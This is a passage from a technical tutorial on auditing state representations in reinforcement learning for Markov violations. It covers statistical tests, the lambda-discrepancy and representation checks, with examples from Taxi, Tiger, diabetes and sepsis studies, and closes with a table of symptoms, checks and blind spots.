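The overseer can start by asking for a list of everything that was observable when the decisions were made but is missing from the state. For each item, the overseer can ask whether any reward or penalty depends on it, whether a competent person who knew it would act differently, and whether the people who made the recorded decisions knew it. These questions would have exposed the delivery robot's missing object, the commuter's missing weather and the hospital's missing severity. They can also catch the hidden-bit example, which passes every Markov test, but they miss variables that nobody thinks to list.

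If the data include the dropped variable, Jong and Stone's statistical test can show whether the best action depends on it. They learn the full task many times to get many estimates of each Q-value. For states that differ only in the variable being tested, they then look for one action that is at least as good as every alternative in all of them. Each comparison gives a number p that tends towards 0 if the action is worse than the alternative. The overall score is

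p = max over a of [min over s and a′ of p(s, a, a′)],

where s ranges over the states being merged and a′ over the other actions. A score below 0.05 means that no single action appears to be best in every state, so the variable matters.

In the four-state example, 25 learning runs gave scores of 0.37 and 0.73 for dropping Y, and about 0.001 or less for dropping X. In the Taxi problem, Jong and Stone tested the passenger's destination at all 25 taxi positions. With a passenger waiting at one landmark, the scores were well above the threshold everywhere. With the passenger on board, they were close to zero except at four positions where driving north was right for every destination.

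Testing variables one at a time can be misleading. If the state contains a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, either copy can be removed, but not both. Passing the test establishes only π*-irrelevance, and a planner can still choose badly with a π*-irrelevant abstraction, as the four-state example showed. The test also takes a lot of computation because it requires solving the full problem repeatedly.

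### Testing whether the past improves predictions

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test of whether the states in recorded decision data are Markov. The test trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the previous state and action from the same inputs. If the current state is Markov, the two models' errors should be unrelated.

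Let Xₜ be the state and action at step t, and let f and g be functions that turn states and actions into numbers. The simplest version of the test averages

[f(next state) − prediction of f from Xₜ] × [g(Xₜ₋₁) − prediction of g from Xₜ].

In the five-state example of Vereecken and colleagues, taking action a in the merged state 2 leads to state 3 if the previous action was a, and to state 4 if it was b. Let f be 1 for state 3 and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 if the previous action was a and 0 if it was b. If both previous actions are equally common, the models of f and g both predict 0.5. The product of their errors is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when the previous action was a, and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 when it was b, so the average is 0.25. If the next state did not depend on the previous action, the positive and negative products would cancel and the average would be zero.

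Under the Markov property, the average is zero if at least one of the two models is correct, which makes the test less sensitive to prediction errors. Each model makes predictions for patients whose data were not used to train it. To look for many kinds of dependence, Shi and colleagues use sines and cosines of random weighted sums as f and g. They try 100 random pairs, repeat the comparison for states up to eight steps further ahead, and take the largest result. They then use a simulation to determine how large that result could be by chance.

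If the test rejects the Markov property, the designer adds the previous step to the state and tests again. Shi and colleagues applied this procedure to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each step lasted an hour, the state contained blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was an insulin dose. With one, two, three and four hours of data in the state, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. Their cutoff was 0.01, so they used four hours of data in the state.

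They then learned policies from three of the people and estimated their value on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the group. The average estimate was −90.8 when the state included one hour of data, −57.5 with two hours, −63.8 with three and −52.6 with four. From five to ten hours, it ranged from −54.9 to −65.1 with no clear trend. This is good evidence that one hour is too little, but weak evidence that four is better than two or eight. The values are also off-policy estimates, not results from people who followed the policies.

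In some problems, no window of past observations is long enough to satisfy the Markov property. In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening identifies the correct door 70 per cent of the time. The next sound has a 64 per cent chance of coming from the left after two sounds from the left, but a 50 per cent chance after one from the right and then one from the left. Each earlier sound adds more information. With 50 to 200 recorded games and a 10 per cent significance level, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost all settings. Adding the tiger's true location to the state reduced the rejection rate to about the level expected by chance.

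Failing to reject the Markov property does not prove that it holds, especially with little data. The test also assumes that the logging policy used only the current state. If doctors also considered earlier readings, the backward model no longer protects against errors in the forward one, and the test can reject the Markov property even when it holds. The test cannot detect the confounding between severe and mild patients because their records have no earlier step to test.

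The test must also use real sequences. Riachi and colleagues report that the AI Clinician's developers checked the Markov property with 500 random walks simulated from their fitted transition matrix. These walks are Markov by construction, so any part of the check that relied on them could not have detected a violation in the patient data.

### Comparing one-step and whole-episode values

A Markov violation can also make two ways of estimating value disagree. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a process moves without reward from one of two observations, left or right, to a third, junction. Junction merges two ground states, one reached from left that gives a reward of 2 and one reached from right that gives no reward. Suppose both routes are equally common, the episode ends after junction, and rewards are not discounted.

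One-step learning values an observation by its immediate reward plus the stored value of the next observation. The junction is worth 1 on average, so left and right both get a value of 1. Whole-episode learning averages the rewards that actually followed each observation, and correctly gives left a value of 2 and right a value of 0:

| Observation | One-step value | Whole-episode value |
|---|---|---|
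| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Junction | 1 | 1 |

The two methods agree at the start and at the junction, so the overall return and the merged state's value look correct. The error appears only at the observations that lead into the merged state.

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turned this disagreement into a measure. A parameter λ sets how much an estimate relies on the rewards that actually followed, from 0 for one-step learning to 1 for whole episodes. The λ-discrepancy is the typical difference between the Q-values for two settings of λ. With settings of 0 and 1, it is

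√E[(Q₀(x, a) − Q₁(x, a))²],

averaged over the abstract states and actions that the policy visits. In the example, one visit in three has a gap of 1, so the discrepancy is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if the observations identify the ground state. They also proved that if any policy has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all policies do. Suppose an agent sees a blue or red signal, walks down a corridor, and must turn up after blue or down after red to earn 1, but has forgotten the signal by the time it turns. If it turns up half the time, whole-episode averaging and one-step learning both give each signal a value of 0.5, so the discrepancy is zero. If it turns up two thirds of the time, whole-episode averaging gives 0.67 for blue and 0.33 for red, while one-step learning still gives 0.5 for both. Slightly changing the policy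 can therefore reveal a violation that was hidden by coincidence.

Some violations stay hidden under every policy. In the Parity Check example, the agent first sees red or blue, then pink or cyan. It should go up after red then pink, or after blue then cyan, and down otherwise. Neither colour is informative on its own, so every observation has an expected return of zero and the discrepancy is always zero. Shi and colleagues' averages also cancel, because each one relates the outcome to a single earlier step. Allen and colleagues consider such cases rare, and found that adding almost any random one-bit memory of the past breaks the symmetry and makes the discrepancy nonzero.

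The discrepancy is also zero if the merged states always occur in the same proportions, whatever happened before. The commuter who ignores the weather would pass, despite losing 12 in value. The discrepancy can also fail to detect violations that don't affect value. In Hutter's four-state example, the states that φ merges have equal values, so the discrepancy is zero even though the history improves predictions of the next state.

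Allen and colleagues also trained agents with memory to reduce the discrepancy. On four large problems, including Battleship and a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, these agents learned faster and finished with higher returns than agents with ordinary memory training. In one problem, where an agent tests and collects rocks, the agents with ordinary memory training learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved.

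The theorems apply to exact values, but an auditor has only estimates. Whole-episode estimates are especially noisy because they include all the randomness of later steps. The auditor should therefore compare a small gap with how much it varies when the episodes are resampled.

### A simpler score that often fails

Mysore's score measures how much the history improves predictions of the next observation. A random forest first predicts that observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and the other from the current step and the two before it. If the linear models' mean squared errors are E₁ and E₂, the score is (E₁ − E₂)/E₁, or zero if this is negative. Mysore's earlier *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used partial correlations instead, which can miss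 non-linear patterns.

Mysore tested the newer score by adding noise that carried over from one step to the next. As the noise became more persistent, the score rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, fell in 8, and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore's explanation is that in tasks with few variables, the forest learns to predict the noise, leaving nothing for the history to help predict. In one pendulum task, the score fell while agents trained with the strongest noise earned −1,191 instead of −166. The more persistent noise was also larger, so the Markov violation may not explain the whole drop in reward.

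The score worked well on a pole-balancing task. When the agent could not see velocities, its return fell from 500 to 43 and the score rose from 0 to 0.42. Adding the two previous observations brought the return back to 500. However, the score was only 0.002 on data from an agent that acted at random. An auditor should test data from both random and trained behaviour, because in the maze with the coloured signal, only data from random behaviour revealed the problem.

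### Comparing cases within a merged state

If the records contain a variable the state leaves out, the overseer can split each merged state by that variable and compare the groups on how often people chose each action and how cases turned out after it, including later rewards. When both differ, as they did between the severe and mild patients, the averages for the merged state are confounded.

If only the outcomes differ between the groups, the averages for a single decision are correct, but the best action may still differ from one group to the other. If only the actions differ and each action has the same results in both groups, merging the groups does not bias the comparison of actions.

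Past treatment is worth including among the variables because, as Liu and colleagues note, two patients with identical measurements may be in very different condition if only one has been treated. This check cannot detect differences in unrecorded variables, and small groups can differ by chance.

### Rebuilding the representation

The overseer can also ask the designers to repeat the process with other random seeds, cluster counts and time steps. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study, restarting k-means changed most of the recommended treatments, and an average score might not have revealed this. The designers should therefore report each version's recommended action for every case as well as the policy's estimated value. Comparing policies with different time steps requires converting the doses first, as Sun and Tang did.

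If versions of the representation lead to different actions with similar values, the actions may be near-ties. If the values differ too, the result depends on an arbitrary choice. If both actions and values agree, the result is stable but can still be wrong, because every version may omit the same variable. In the patient example, a model without severity would not recommend treatment under any random seed.

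Designers sometimes build many representations and keep the best one. Riachi and colleagues report that the AI Clinician's developers learned a policy for each of 500 clusterings and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. This method favours policies whose values are overestimated by chance. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be about three standard deviations too high on average. The chosen policy's value therefore needs to be estimated again, using data from patients who played no part in the selection.

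The reward definition can also affect the result. When Liu and colleagues added rewards for short-term reductions in predicted mortality, the average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 ml per four hours.

### Evaluating on a finer state

If a policy uses a coarse state, an analyst can evaluate it on a finer one, as with the severity-based weights in the patient example. Riachi and colleagues warn that a policy's validity is hard to judge when it is evaluated on the same representation it was learned on.

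In a second version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulation, the learning program had access to glucose and diabetes status. Importance sampling on new patients then gave a median estimate close to the policy's true value. But the fitted model's estimate was still too high, probably because the records contained too few examples of some treatments. A finer state therefore works best with held-out patients and an evaluation method that does not depend entirely on the fitted model.

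Greater detail also makes the estimates noisier, and it does not remove confounding by anything that the finer state still omits.

### Running the policy

The most direct check is to run the policy in the ground problem or in a simulator that includes the dropped variables. This measures the reward the policy actually earns and can include situations it normally avoids. A simulator built from the policy's own clusters is not enough.

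One can also measure how much missing information hurts performance by training agents that receive more of it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game Battleship. One agent sees only whether its last shot hit, another sees all its past hits and misses, and a third also sees where the ships are. The performance gap between the first two agents shows how much memory could help. The third agent's further advantage comes from information the other two never received.

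Differences in training can hide or reverse these gaps. Tao and colleagues found that, in some simulated walking tasks, agents with memory but only partial information outperformed memoryless agents that saw the full state. Network size and the number of parallel simulations also affected the results, and they recommend keeping such settings the same for all agents. A small gap alone therefore does not show that the dropped information is unimportant.

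In their own set of tasks, Tao and colleagues confirmed that agents with more information did better. They then tested three memory methods, including the λ-discrepancy. Agents using any of the three did better than agents without memory but did not match those with more information.

### Repairing the representation

If a check identifies a variable that matters, the obvious repair is to split the merged states by that variable. McCallum's U-tree algorithm does this automatically, adding a variable when its values predict different future rewards. Jong and Stone point out that U-tree calculates those rewards partly from the current representation, so errors in the representation can affect which variables it adds, and it cannot guarantee an optimal abstraction. Splitting can also make the learned policy worse, as the commuter's thermometer did, so the designer should repeat the checks afterwards.

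Jong and Stone instead keep the full state and let the agent use the abstraction temporarily. They place each abstraction inside an "option", a sub-policy that can run for several steps. The agent can start an option only where the dropped variables appear not to affect the best action. The option ends when the agent leaves that region, and also has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step inside it. A top-level policy uses the full state to choose between these options and ordinary actions.

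In the four-state example, a sub-policy that ignores Y learns to choose the dashed action at X = 0 and earns 2 in total. At the top level, the agent can compare this with the 3 it gets from choosing solid, and reject the sub-policy. Because every ordinary action remains available, the agent can still reach the ground optimum even if the abstraction is wrong.

Jong and Stone tested the method on the Taxi problem. They ran Q-learning 25 times on the original five-by-five grid, which took about 75,000 steps per run, and used their statistical test to find variables that could be dropped. A simple program then turned the results into rules. One rule correctly ignored the destination until the passenger was on board. Another wrongly ignored the north–south position whenever the taxi carried a passenger along the right-hand edge, although one destination was in the upper-right corner.

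They then moved these rules to ten-by-ten grids with new obstacles, where the agent learned new sub-policies. Over 25 trials, the agent reached an optimal policy much faster on average than ordinary Q-learning, even though it had more Q-values to estimate and one of its rules was faulty. The comparison leaves out the nearly 1.9 million steps used to discover the abstractions, so the method is most useful when the same rules apply to many later tasks. The method also needs the full state during use, so it cannot help a controller whose sensors don't record the dropped variable.

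| Symptom | Check | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty or known risk does not change the policy's behaviour | List the dropped variables and what depends on them | Variables that nobody thinks to list |
| Earlier steps improve predictions | Shi and colleagues' test | Missing information that leaves no trace in the history |
| One-step and whole-episode values disagree | λ-discrepancy, with slightly varied policies | Differences that cancel out, as in Parity Check |
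| People chose different actions for cases in the same state | Compare actions and outcomes within each merged state | Unrecorded variables |
| Recommendations change when the designers repeat the process | Rebuild with other seeds, cluster counts and time steps | Omissions shared by every version |
| Never acting, or acting at random, scores well | Evaluate on a finer state with held-out cases | Unrecorded variables and too few matching records |
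| The policy earns less than its estimated value | Run it in the ground problem or a full simulator | Anything the simulator leaves out |
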